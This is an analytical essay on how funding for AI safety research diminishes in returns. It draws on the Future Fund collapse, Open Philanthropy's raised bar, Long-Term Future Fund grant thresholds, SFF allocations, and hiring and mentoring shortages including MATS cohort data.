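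The open call was more disappointing. It drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4% of them. Staff had hoped that technology founders with some sympathy for the cause would start new projects if the invitation was clear and applying was easy. Few did, and most of the interesting applications came from people already in the field or in effective altruism. This suggests that founders were scarce, though three weeks isn't long for someone with a full-time job to plan a new organisation.

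The search for projects that could grow very large also went worse than expected. The fund's 41 grants of at least $500,000 totaled $109 million, while the other 221 totaled about $22 million. Worthwhile small grants were fairly easy to find, but at their average size of about $100,000, a funder would need to make 10,000 of them to spend $1 billion. How fast returns diminish therefore depends partly on how small a grant the funder has time to make.

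People in the field later remembered the Future Fund as having a low bar. Its 4% acceptance rate is only weak evidence against this, because the rate also depends on who applies. The regrants are better evidence. Staff estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of them, by value, without giving the regrantors' judgement much extra weight. The other 20%, worth about $6 million, went to projects that were either weaker or good in ways the staff couldn't recognise, depending on whose judgement was right.

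The fund could learn more about this because it had partly randomised who received their own budgets and who could only recommend grants. It planned to review the programme systematically after the trial ended in October, but FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

### The collapse and a higher bar

According to a commenter on John Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), the bankruptcy left some grantees with promises but no money, and others afraid to spend the money they had received. They feared a clawback, in which the people winding up a bankrupt company try to recover what it gave away before it failed. The commenter was reconstructing events from inside the field and gave no figures.

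Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but announced in November 2022 that it would have to raise its bar for longtermist grants. It paused most new commitments for what it hoped would be about a month, with exceptions for urgent grants that seemed very likely to pass. FTX was one reason. Others were that Open Philanthropy's own capital had fallen with the stock market, including the shares of Meta, where Moskovitz made his fortune, that its spending had been rising, and that the longtermist community had been growing. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost Future Fund money to apply, but warned them that it would judge them by its usual standard and that the bar would probably rise.

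Commenters on the November announcement disagreed about how the loss affected the marginal return on funding. One argued that the people, ideas and grantmakers were still there, so each remaining dollar should now do more good than usual. This is the standard prediction when a budget shrinks and the available opportunities stay the same. Another commenter did not think FTX's approval proved a project was worth saving, and suggested that if the weakest fifth of its projects fell below the funding bar, they might deserve only three months of money to close down.

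By January 2023, Open Philanthropy had set a new funding bar. Staff roughly ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's. One grant ranked above another if staff would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Sometimes they ranked parts of a grant separately, since the first $1 million for a project might be much more valuable than the next. They then divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier.

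The new rule was to fund grants in tier 4 and above, and those in tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant didn't take too long to investigate. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's past longtermist spending would have met the standard for tier 4, and about 70% that for tier 5. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still qualify.

This ranking is close to a real returns curve, although it covers pandemics and community building as well as AI. Its main weakness is that the published figures rank the grants without giving their values, so they don't show how much higher the new bar was. One way to estimate the increase is to assume that returns follow a power law. With Cook and Corlouer's central exponent of 0.3, removing the lowest-ranked 45% of spending would raise the marginal return by about 52%. The increase would range from 71% with an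 exponent of 0.1 to 27% with an exponent of 0.6.

One commenter guessed that the worst tier 4 grants and the best tier 5 grants were about equally good, and that the rankings might easily be wrong by a tier. If so, the curve was fairly flat around the bar. Tier 5 held about 30% of the money, so a small change in the standard could affect many grants.

Open Philanthropy set the bar by asking how much it could spend each year if its capital had to last 20 to 50 years. Staff chose a level of spending that could roughly double and still leave enough capital to last about 20 years. Karnofsky had tried basing the bar on estimates of how much good each dollar would do, and had seen others try it, but he didn't trust the results enough to act on them.

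The period over which a funder plans to spend its money matters a great deal under short timelines. If investments earn 5% a year, a funder can spend about 5.5% of its starting fortune each year for 50 years, 8% for 20 years, or 23% for five years. The five-year budget is nearly three times the 20-year one, and at an exponent of 0.3, spending that much would lower the marginal return by about half. Open Philanthropy was short of money in 2023 relative to its aim of making the money last for decades.

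Karnofsky attributed the higher bar both to the loss of other funding and to growth in the longtermist community and related fields such as AI alignment. He also expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending to stay level or rise in the coming years, because many more good projects now lacked a funder. If the list of projects were fixed, a higher bar would mean lower spending, so the two can rise together only if the funder's list has grown.

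### The reversal in 2023

In July 2023, Wentworth, a researcher with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, reported that grantmakers in alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) had begun to run short of money in the previous month or two. For years before that, they had told him they had money left over after funding everything promising. He had heard that a new programme, Lightspeed Grants, had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants, was also short of money. He wasn't a grantmaker himself and was relying mostly on word of mouth.

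Several commenters with direct knowledge supported him. Someone from the Long-Term Future Fund confirmed that it could use more money, and others said the same about two research nonprofits, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety. The commenter from FAR AI would still rather hire a researcher who met its standards than receive that person's donations, but thought the two were much closer in value than before.

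The same commenter also said that organisations could save money by negotiating harder with suppliers, putting people in open-plan offices, and moving cash from accounts that paid no interest into funds that paid about 5%. Many of these savings would have little or no effect on the work. If so, some of the money that organisations received in the good years had bought very little. A list of projects doesn't show this kind of diminishing returns, because it happens inside projects that are already above the bar.

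Not everyone agreed that the field lacked money. One commenter reported that Open Philanthropy staff at a conference had said they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. Someone else objected that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants because less money was available, as a funder does when money is the limit.

Open Philanthropy's January rule suggests that both were partly right. Money determined which grants fell into the doubtful fifth tier, and staff time then helped determine which of those it made. Late in 2023, Open Philanthropy was hiring for more than 20 positions on global catastrophic risks. Karnofsky had complained in 2021, when money was plentiful, about a lack of people to judge projects, so the vetting shortage continued after the surplus ended.

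A commenter's figures for 2022 help explain why people in different parts of the field had such different impressions of how scarce funding was. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants that averaged about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 that averaged $38,000. If a small grant takes about as much work as a large one, as the commenter suggested, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy gives out over 30 times as much money per hour of work. A large funder with too few staff will therefore tend to favour big grants to established groups. An unknown researcher who needs $20,000 has to ask a smaller fund, which may have run out of money. Another commenter had heard that wealthy people were offering money to AI safety professors who had no good way to spend it.

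When the Future Fund collapsed, AI safety lost a donor that had been giving at almost the same rate as Open Philanthropy, the field's largest. Open Philanthropy gave just over $70 million to AI safety in 2022, by the commenter's count. The Future Fund had given $20 million to AI in under four months, a pace of at least $60 million a year.

Wentworth thought that when established researchers can't get money, grants for recruiting and teaching beginners immediately make much less sense to a grantmaker. But those grants also help generate the field's future projects, so a funding shortage that lasts several years could leave fewer good opportunities when money returns.

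One participant in the discussion was much gloomier about large budgets and would have preferred no funding to public funding. If governments spent $100 billion a year on alignment, this participant argued, people whose projects only looked relevant would come to make up over 90% of the field and would decide what counted as success. The participant compared this with cancer research, where a tenfold cut in funding might plausibly do little harm. An opponent replied that even a very inefficient system achieves more than a few hundred perfectly coordinated people would, and that alignment had fewer researchers than a relatively small field such as linguistics. Since $100 billion is about 1,400 times what Open Philanthropy spent in 2022, the argument has little bearing on whether the field could use another $50 million.

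### Two changes at once

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one thing and leaves everything else alone. The FTX bankruptcy is a promising candidate because it reduced funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of AI safety projects. A steep rise in the marginal return afterwards would suggest that returns diminish quickly as funding grows. However, the list of projects was also changing, which could have affected the marginal return too.

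The commenter who described the clawbacks thought that FTX had caused much of this change. Its money, and the promise of more, had started projects and encouraged people to join the field. When the money disappeared, many of those people stayed and applied to other funders. The commenter believed this was the main reason several grant rounds received too many applications in 2023.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. In July 2023, Wentworth wrote that alignment had "gone mainstream", and he expected more researchers and more funders, though the researchers might arrive first. Another commenter was amazed at how many skilled people at a London conference were moving from other fields into interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. These are impressions, and they don't show how many people came because of ChatGPT and how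 many because of FTX.

Suppose the field in the five-project example starts with $4 million and projects A to E, so the next million is worth 1 point. If the budget drops to $2 million, the next million is worth 5 points. If projects F and G also arrive, it is worth 8. An observer who didn't notice F and G would attribute the whole 7-point increase to the budget cut, which alone would have caused an increase of 4, and would think the curve was much steeper than it is.

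When a grantee abandoned by the Future Fund applies to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy has one more project to consider, and its own curve shifts. The project was already on the list for AI safety as a whole, so the field has lost money but not gained a project. Open Philanthropy's higher bar therefore reflects a mixture of less money in the field, more projects in the field, and projects that moved from one funder to another.

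Comparing 2021 with mid-2023 avoids part of the problem, because the Future Fund wasn't making grants in either year. Open Philanthropy later reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss, which would leave them about a quarter below where they started. Yet grantmakers had gone from a surplus to a shortage. With an exponent of 0.3, cutting the budget by a quarter raises the marginal return by only about 22%, which seems too little to explain such a complete reversal. Growth in the list of projects probably explains a good part of the reversal.

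Changed expectations could explain some of the rest. In 2021, longtermist funders could expect Bankman-Fried's fortune to pay for good projects later, so their own last dollar looked less valuable. Once the fortune was gone, they had reason to raise their bar for funding, even for projects that FTX had never funded.

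## Grant scores and the projects that just miss funding

Open Philanthropy set its funding bar partly by deciding how long its money should last. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a much smaller fund that mostly backed individuals and new projects, generally didn't save money from one year to the next. It raised its bar when donations fell and expected to lower it when they rose. Its bar is therefore a better measure of the balance between money and good applications in a given year. Between August 2023 and November 2024, the LTFF published three descriptions of grants near its bar.

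### What each budget would buy

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) describes how the fund chose grants. Each application had a lead fund manager, who scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it, and the fund made the grant if the average score was above a threshold. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263, for about $9.1 million.

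In August 2023 Caleb Parikh, who led the fund's parent organisation, EA Funds, ranked the previous six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. The running total showed how far down the list a given budget would reach.

| Budget for six months | Matching threshold | When the fund used that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $1m or less | above 2.9 | Not by August 2023 |
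| Between $1m and $5m | 2.9 | From July 2023 |
| About $5m | 2.5 | November 2022 to July 2023 |
| About $7.5m | 2.0 | Before November 2022 |
| About $10m | below 2.0 | Never |

Parikh and a colleague, Linch Zhang, then picked applications at random from each budget range, and Zhang blended them into fictional examples. With only $100,000, the fund would pay $40,000 for a four-month fellowship for a key senior contractor at a leading AI safety organisation. It would also pay $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to spend a year looking for new ways that advanced models fail. With $1 million, it would add $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to try a new approach to interpretability and $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety.

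At $5 million, the additions include $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher, $2,500 for a paper on antitrust law and AI safety, and $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish. At $7.5 million, the fund would give $85,000 to someone who wanted to move to a more theoretical subject after an earlier grant to learn machine learning safety had produced little. It would also pay $58,000 for a communications firm to train staff at longtermist organisations. At $10 million, it would pay for a $75,000 master's degree in conflict and security, and $2,000 for a student to present a conference paper that the fund managers didn't think was very important.

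The top of this list is clearly better than the bottom, but neighbouring tiers are hard to tell apart. The master's graduate with a senior collaborator sounds at least as promising as the physics student, but funding them costs ten times as much. Zhang also described a common type of application near the bar, from a recent graduate of a top university with some interest in the field and an unexciting research proposal. A typical application of this type would have narrowly passed a bar of 2.0 and narrowly missed a bar of 2.5.

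The lower tiers probably somewhat understate the value extra money would have had. Parikh and Zhang assumed that applications wouldn't improve if the fund had more to spend, but they also said that with $10 million the fund might look for better projects itself or reconsider its policy against saving.

### Why the scores don't measure the fall in value

A score of zero was supposed to mean that a grant was worth no more than burning the money, and a negative score that it would do harm. If the managers had applied this scale strictly, a grant scored 2.5 might have been 25% better per dollar than one scored 2.0, but they did not apply it strictly. One manager usually gave a low positive score to a grant that looked slightly harmful, so that colleagues with more confidence in the grant could outvote that manager. Another gave such grants negative scores but offered to change the scores.

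The managers were also mainly trying to judge whether an application would clear the bar, so they scored it less carefully when the answer was obvious. The scores are therefore least precise for the best grants, where a steep returns curve would fall fastest.

How much the marginal return falls between $5 million and $7.5 million depends on how we interpret the scoring scale. If scores are proportional to value per dollar, it falls by 20%, which corresponds to an exponent η of about 0.45. If each extra point means twice as much value, it falls by 29%, and η is about 0.15. If each extra point means ten times as much, it falls by 68%, far more than the 33% that logarithmic returns would imply. The ranking is the same under all three interpretations, so we can't use it to choose between them.

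Averaging scores is also a problem because managers could disagree strongly about the same grant. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, describes a $99,330 grant to a group that maintains websites and other online services for people in AI safety. The manager in charge strongly supported it, but two others who examined it closely weren't convinced it met the bar. It passed after a vote. The fund's general policy was to lean towards making a grant if one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because it expected a few large successes to account for much of its impact. An average score doesn't distinguish such a grant from one that every manager finds mildly good.

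Scores are predictions, so one way to test them is to check whether grants that scored 3.5 later achieved more than grants that scored 2.5. This is hard because people can disagree about what a grant achieved, even afterwards. Zhang thought that work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding readable concepts inside a model, was among the most meaningful AI safety advances of 2023. Researchers the fund had paid did some of this work. A senior figure in the field objected that research on the same idea by the AI company Anthropic was much more valuable, and that the independent work hadn't provided enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible but didn't have the expertise to judge.

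One alternative to scoring is to estimate the cost of reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which SoGive commissioned, was published in July 2026 but written a few years earlier. It argues that funders should be eager to pay about $5.4 million per basis point, because at that price they could eliminate the risk by spending everything they have. It suggests quickly discarding projects that cost more than about $3 billion per basis point, which is roughly what it would cost to employ tens of millions of people for decades to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe.

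The estimate for technical AI safety research ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The top of that range is almost 700 times the bottom, so the method can't detect a fall of 20%, or even 68%, between one LTFF budget and the next.

The author had first hoped to use the LTFF as the standard for comparing other grants, but decided against it, partly because the fund had "reasonably steep diminishing returns", which would make its bar shift. The author gives no calculation to support this, and the bar could have shifted a lot even if returns diminished slowly, given large enough changes in donations and applications. The author also thought that the fund spent only about an hour on each grant and that the value of its grants might vary a hundredfold between years. These are better reasons not to treat its bar as a fixed standard.

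### The same money, a higher bar

By August 2023, funding every application that scored above 2.0 would have cost about $7.5 million over six months. The fund had never spent that much in six months when 2.0 was its threshold, before November 2022, because it hadn't received enough applications above the bar. Parikh and Zhang attributed the change to more and better applications in 2023.

The size of the increase is harder to estimate. The fund gave away about $10 million in 2022 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*), or about $5 million per six months, mostly with a threshold of 2.0. By mid-2023, $5 million would have covered only projects scoring 2.5 or higher. If $5 million was roughly enough to fund every project above 2.0 in 2022, the supply of such projects grew by about half in a year. The fund could have given more than $5 million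 in its best half-year, in which case the growth was smaller.

Better applications would have raised the threshold even if donations hadn't changed, as projects F and G did in the earlier example.

Some of the new applicants had probably lost Future Fund money. Others were MATS participants who wanted to continue research they had begun there. The LTFF's 2023 appeal to donors described these applications as unusually good. The LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's better applicants had also applied there. Her estimate doesn't show how many LTFF applicants had previously applied to FTX.

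The comparison also assumes that a 2.0 in 2023 meant the same as a 2.0 in 2022. Managers scored applications with the threshold in mind, so raising it may have changed their scores. A manager who thought an application deserved funding under the new rule would have had to give it at least a 2.9.

Separate evidence that the supply of good opportunities grew comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, 2024 and 2025. In the 2021 round, which distributed $9.6 million, Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applicants. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports that by 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, their quality was consistently higher, and essentially all the organisations wanted to expand. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports even more good applications, with many applicants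 growing beyond what the fund could support. Mowshowitz found good uses for money more easily than before, even though the 2025 round recommended $34 million, over three times the 2021 amount.

Mowshowitz's opinions about AI may have changed between 2021 and 2025, which would affect what he counted as a worthy application. But these rounds mostly funded organisations rather than individuals and used a different process from the LTFF's, so similar reports from both funds make it less likely that the growth was only a change in how one group of managers scored applications.

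### Near misses in 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the LTFF described ten fictionalised versions of the best applications it had recently turned down for lack of money, for grants of $7,000 to $130,000. One applicant had seven years of experience as a software engineer and asked for $50,000 to move into AI safety. Another had less than three years of work experience and asked for $40,000 for six months of AI policy work in Washington. A third had published two workshop papers and planned to build lie detectors for language models.

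Someone who appeared to know the grants well said in the comments that those just above the bar looked much the same as those just below it, although there had been a sharp drop in quality around the bar in the past. If this is right, the returns curve near the bar was fairly flat in late 2023, and a moderate budget increase would have bought more work of almost the same quality. The comment also suggests that the curve's steepness had changed over time.

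Zhang and colleagues report that the funding bar peaked around September 2023 and was back to roughly its early 2023 level by spring 2024. They told donors to think of the November rejections as grants the fund would now narrowly accept.

The Long-Term Future Fund published another list in November 2024, with nine composite grants from $6,000 to $175,000. They included $105,000 for a biosecurity researcher who had proposed screening guidelines that international consortiums had already adopted, and $25,000 for a legal scholar to finish a book on catastrophic AI risk. A $50,000 grant would go to an AI safety group in Southeast Asia that had grown from 20 active members to more than 250.

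These applicants look stronger than the 2023 ones, even though the fund's last reported bar was lower. That is consistent with a pool that was still improving, but the two lists aren't really comparable. The 2023 list contained only rejections, while the 2024 list mixed narrow rejections with narrow acceptances without separating them, as one reader complained. The 2024 descriptions also say much more about each applicant's past achievements, which could make similar people look more impressive.

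A lower price can also lift an application above the funding bar. The fund fairly often offered applicants less than they had asked for. If a project can go ahead unchanged on 80% of its budget, its value per dollar rises by 25%, which may be enough to clear the bar. However, a 20% cut was often unattractive to people who had other options. Treating prices as fixed therefore slightly overstates how quickly good grants run out, at least for applicants who can manage with less.

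Publishing the bar can change who applies. After the August 2023 article, one reader wrote that it had made them somewhat less inclined to seek funding for their own work and more inclined to earn money to donate. A fund saves time and loses little if many weak applicants make the same decision. But while it is trying to explain how good its marginal grants are, it may also put off strong, modest applicants, which would make the pool worse. Parikh worried about this too, but decided it was better to be open.

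The fund was also raising money when it published these lists, so it had a reason to choose attractive examples. In August 2023 it chose examples at random, which somewhat limited its ability to do so. It also told readers not to donate if they knew of a better use for their money, and some of its lower-tier examples seem unlikely to attract donors.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced in August 2026 that it was closing, with about $3.7 million left. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh said the fund could spend this without lowering its bar much. About a quarter was to go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and most of the rest to projects in a new shared funding round, so the LTFF wouldn't have to spend it all on its usual applicants.

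The LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million over its whole life, according to EA Funds. Muehlhauser expected one new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move roughly that much in their first year. The LTFF's lists cover the cheaper projects in the field, where $100,000 is a large grant, so they may be of little use for predicting what happens when a funder tries to spend another $100 million.

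### Open calls for larger projects

More recent calls for proposals cover larger grants. The first round of the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The Alignment Project puts the total at over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that an earlier and broader programme for making society more resilient to AI received over 300 applications and made 20 grants of up to £200,000. ACX Grants (2025), which funds projects in many fields, is another comparison.

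| Call | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| Alignment Project, first round | over 800 | 60 | under 8% |
| UK resilience grants | over 300 | 20 | under 7% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |

A low acceptance rate, such as the Future Fund's 4%, doesn't show how many good projects went unfunded. The ACX organisers rejected 612 proposals and said many contained great ideas they couldn't fund, sometimes because they lacked the money and sometimes because they couldn't investigate an idea deeply enough to feel comfortable with it. Other proposals were good but didn't suit the programme, and a few were delusional.

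The Alignment Project started with £15 million, and new partners had added £12 million by the time it announced its grants. At the same average grant size, £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60. We would learn a lot about the returns curve by comparing the 33rd-ranked project with the 60th, but the announcement doesn't include scores or a ranking.

Open Philanthropy's technical safety call in early 2025 was a better test of demand because its budget was flexible. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). Researchers could start with a 300-word summary, and Open Philanthropy encouraged them to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. It described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand. When the budget is flexible,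 the amount a funder spends is a better indicator of quality than its acceptance rate, especially when applying takes little effort.

The call's bar also varied. It was higher for new organisations and for some of the 21 research topics. The LTFF had similarly raised its bar for interpretability grants because other funders had become more interested in them. So a project can miss the bar because another funder is likely to pay for similar work, even if the project would do as much good as one that passes.

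### Curves for each organisation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to recording actual marginal returns. Its evaluators estimate how valuable extra funding would be at different amounts instead of giving each application one score, so the first $100,000 for an organisation can be worth more than the next. Software combines these estimates with Jaan Tallinn's judgement of how far to trust each evaluator.

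The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its 2025 round to distribute $10–20 million but recommended $34.33 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). About 28% of the recommended total was matching pledges, which organisations receive only if other donors also give.

How much the round could absorb seems to have depended heavily on which group of evaluators judged the applications. The fund expected to give $2–4 million through each of two specialised groups, one for freedom and one for fairness. The freedom group recommended $14 million and the fairness group $1.8 million, although evaluators often considered applications meant for other groups. The totals also depended on how much Tallinn trusted each evaluator, so they don't measure only how opinions of the applicants differed.

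The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates how the fund would have distributed another $5 million or $15 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million but $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million and $990,000 of the next $10 million.

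The extra money would mostly pay for further growth at organisations that the round had already funded, so returns can diminish within an organisation even if no project on the list is obviously bad. In the LTFF's examples, by contrast, a larger budget reaches weaker applicants.

METR's share may have grown partly because Tallinn had specified how to divide only the first $5 million among the evaluators, so the fund had to extrapolate for the other $10 million. That changed the balance between evaluators and also moved them further along their curves. The published results also give dollar amounts without the underlying values, so they show where the next million would go but not how much less good it would do.

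The curves themselves may be inaccurate. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the fund's evaluators complained that some colleagues didn't know how to express their views in the software, and that they paid too little attention to how long an applicant's existing money would last and whether Good Ventures would fund the applicant instead. An evaluator who overlooks a likely Good Ventures grant will place the organisation too high on its returns curve and overestimate what the next dollar would add.

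## Shortages of researchers, mentors and founders

Most AI safety funding pays people, so how fast returns diminish depends partly on how quickly it produces more people who can do the work well. In April 2026, a newcomer to the field reviewed about three years of posts and documents on AI safety hiring and described several separate shortages.

Junior technical researchers are plentiful. Research fellowships pay people to spend a few months on a project under a mentor. They were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Senior researchers who can direct such work are scarce, as are research managers, who help other researchers plan projects and make progress on them but don't have to be great researchers themselves.

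There are 15 to 20 policy fellowships, with perhaps several hundred graduates a year. At least a few of them took fewer people than they had room for. Employers want people who understand both the technology and how governments work. Many jobs also require living in Washington or Brussels, a particular citizenship or a law degree.

Operations staff handle finance, hiring and contracts, and run programmes. An organisation can hire an accountant from any field, but a head of operations usually has to know AI safety, and few experienced managers do. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. An unfilled operations post can stop an organisation from hiring several researchers.

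The review relies heavily on a few sources that publish a lot, mainly MATS and Coefficient Giving, and some of its numbers come from the author's unpublished research. Its evidence on policy jobs is especially thin.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. If both figures are roughly right, the fellowships now produce about two graduates a year for every existing job.

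The author searched for organisations and guessed how many safety staff each one had from its website, LinkedIn and its publications. The technical list has 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Some readers thought the company numbers were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the method counts the staff of AI safety organisations and misses university researchers who do the same work without using the label. The author agreed. The method also overcounts in places. An employee of a research centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

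The growth rate is less reliable than the total. A fitted curve shows technical staff increasing by 21% a year, but it uses each organisation's present size for every year since it began. A group that grew from 3 people to 30 therefore counts as 30 from its first year, which makes growth look too slow.

Conference papers support the academic's criticism. An automated classification of papers accepted at two of the three main machine learning conferences in 2026 labelled 999 of them, or 8.3%, as AI safety. In 2019 the share across all three was 0.3%. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The definition of safety was broad, and the search missed some links, but most of this research seems to come from people the headcount leaves out. If a funder can interest some of them in more important problems,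 it doesn't have to wait for new researchers to be trained.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That implies a few hundred people, but the estimate is too rough to show whether the field grew after 2025.

### Capable applicants without jobs

In 2023, when money was short, Marius Hobbhahn argued that the field had far more capable applicants than jobs. He had recently started Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and thought the applicants in its hiring round at the time could have staffed a handful of new organisations. Other people who seemed employable failed to get into training programmes, or finished MATS and then struggled to find full-time work.

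Hobbhahn guessed that capable people outnumbered places by about 2 to 1, counting only those who could contribute within a month of starting, and by about 20 to 1, counting everyone who could contribute within half a year with decent mentoring. He had no solid method for either figure, but together they suggest that most of the surplus consisted of people who would need a senior colleague's help before they were useful.

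He proposed starting more organisations. He thought a handful of existing ones could perhaps grow the field tenfold in four years, but wanted tenfold growth every two years because he expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier. Funders could offer groups of up to five fairly junior researchers $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, including salary and computing. He believed that even if more than half of the new organisations failed, the field would lose little, because many of their staff would otherwise have done no safety work.

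Hobbhahn argued that new organisations could ease the shortage of mentors, which some people saw as the real limit. He thought many potential mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had little reason to take on beginners, and that some fairly junior people could become good mentors if new organisations gave them the chance. This seems reasonable for people who have managed teams elsewhere, but less convincing for research judgement, which employers later described as perhaps the hardest skill to teach.

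### Why organisations reject good people and still can't fill posts

Employers gave a different explanation for the surplus when John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. They said each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and reject promising applicants who need more.

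Suppose an organisation has four senior researchers, each already supervising as many juniors as they can manage. It is advertising for a fifth, and meanwhile rejects 200 promising juniors because it has too few senior researchers to supervise them. A donation would let it hire one of the 200, but that person would take supervision time from its current juniors. If it found a fifth senior researcher, it could hire several of them.

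Some rejected applicants may not need much supervision, but employers have trouble identifying them. Employers rely most on having worked with an applicant, or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. Some employers found three-month fellowship projects too short to show who could work independently. Others suggested four-week trials, which would produce little research but let them assess four to five times as many people. This shortage of vetting affects job applicants as well as grant applicants.

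AI tools may be making the problem worse. Teichman's interviewees reported that experienced engineers got more from the tools than juniors did, because they could recognise and correct badly designed code that juniors often accepted. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, training more people for that work will become less valuable even if funders don't increase their spending on it.

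In 2026 the testing group METR was hiring strong candidates, but evidently too few to grow as much as it wanted. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and that a lack of talent was the real limit on its growth. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, METR had 35 staff and wanted to be many times larger. It was offering up to $503,000 a year for some posts. Yet METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) attributes its recent hires to strong interest from candidates and support from donors. Those hires included researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer.

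When organisations recruit from each other, a count of new hires overstates what extra money adds to the field. A METR employee said that only two or three of its staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining, but someone else who looked through the staff list recognised about half as people who had spent years working on safety projects or looking for them.

### What MATS's figures show

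MATS publishes more data than most training programmes. The table combines data from its *Summer 2022*, its retrospective on winter 2023–24 (MATS, 2024) and its *Summer 2025*, along with the approximate size of a 2026 cohort from *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (MATS, 2026).

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
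| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

The number of MATS mentors grew about fourteenfold in four years, while the number of fellows grew fourfold. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80. It accepted 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026.

This is consistent with employers saying that supervisors are scarce, because MATS asks much less of mentors than employers ask of supervisors. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor over 10 to 12 weeks, and MATS's research managers also meet most fellows weekly. Plenty of senior people will mentor on those terms alongside a full-time job, but an employer needs someone to supervise a junior researcher for years.

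In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS. Mentors could review 804 of them and ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, put the cost of an additional fellow at $40,800 in late 2025, up from the $35,000 MATS quoted a year earlier. At the newer price, places for everyone on the waiting list would have cost about $2.6 million. If MATS had doubled the cohort, ranked applicants would have filled only half of the new places. Mentors may have ranked only as many people as they expected to need, so there were probably more good applicants. Still, the figures suggest that at this level a few million dollars can turn a shortage of places into a shortage of people whom mentors want.

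Most fellows stay in the field. Kidd reported that 80% of alumni from before 2025 were working on AI safety and that 10% had founded safety organisations or teams. By December 2026, MATS put the share working on AI safety at 75% for alumni from before 2026. The lower figure might mean that the number of jobs isn't growing as fast as the number of graduates, or that the newest alumni are still looking for work.

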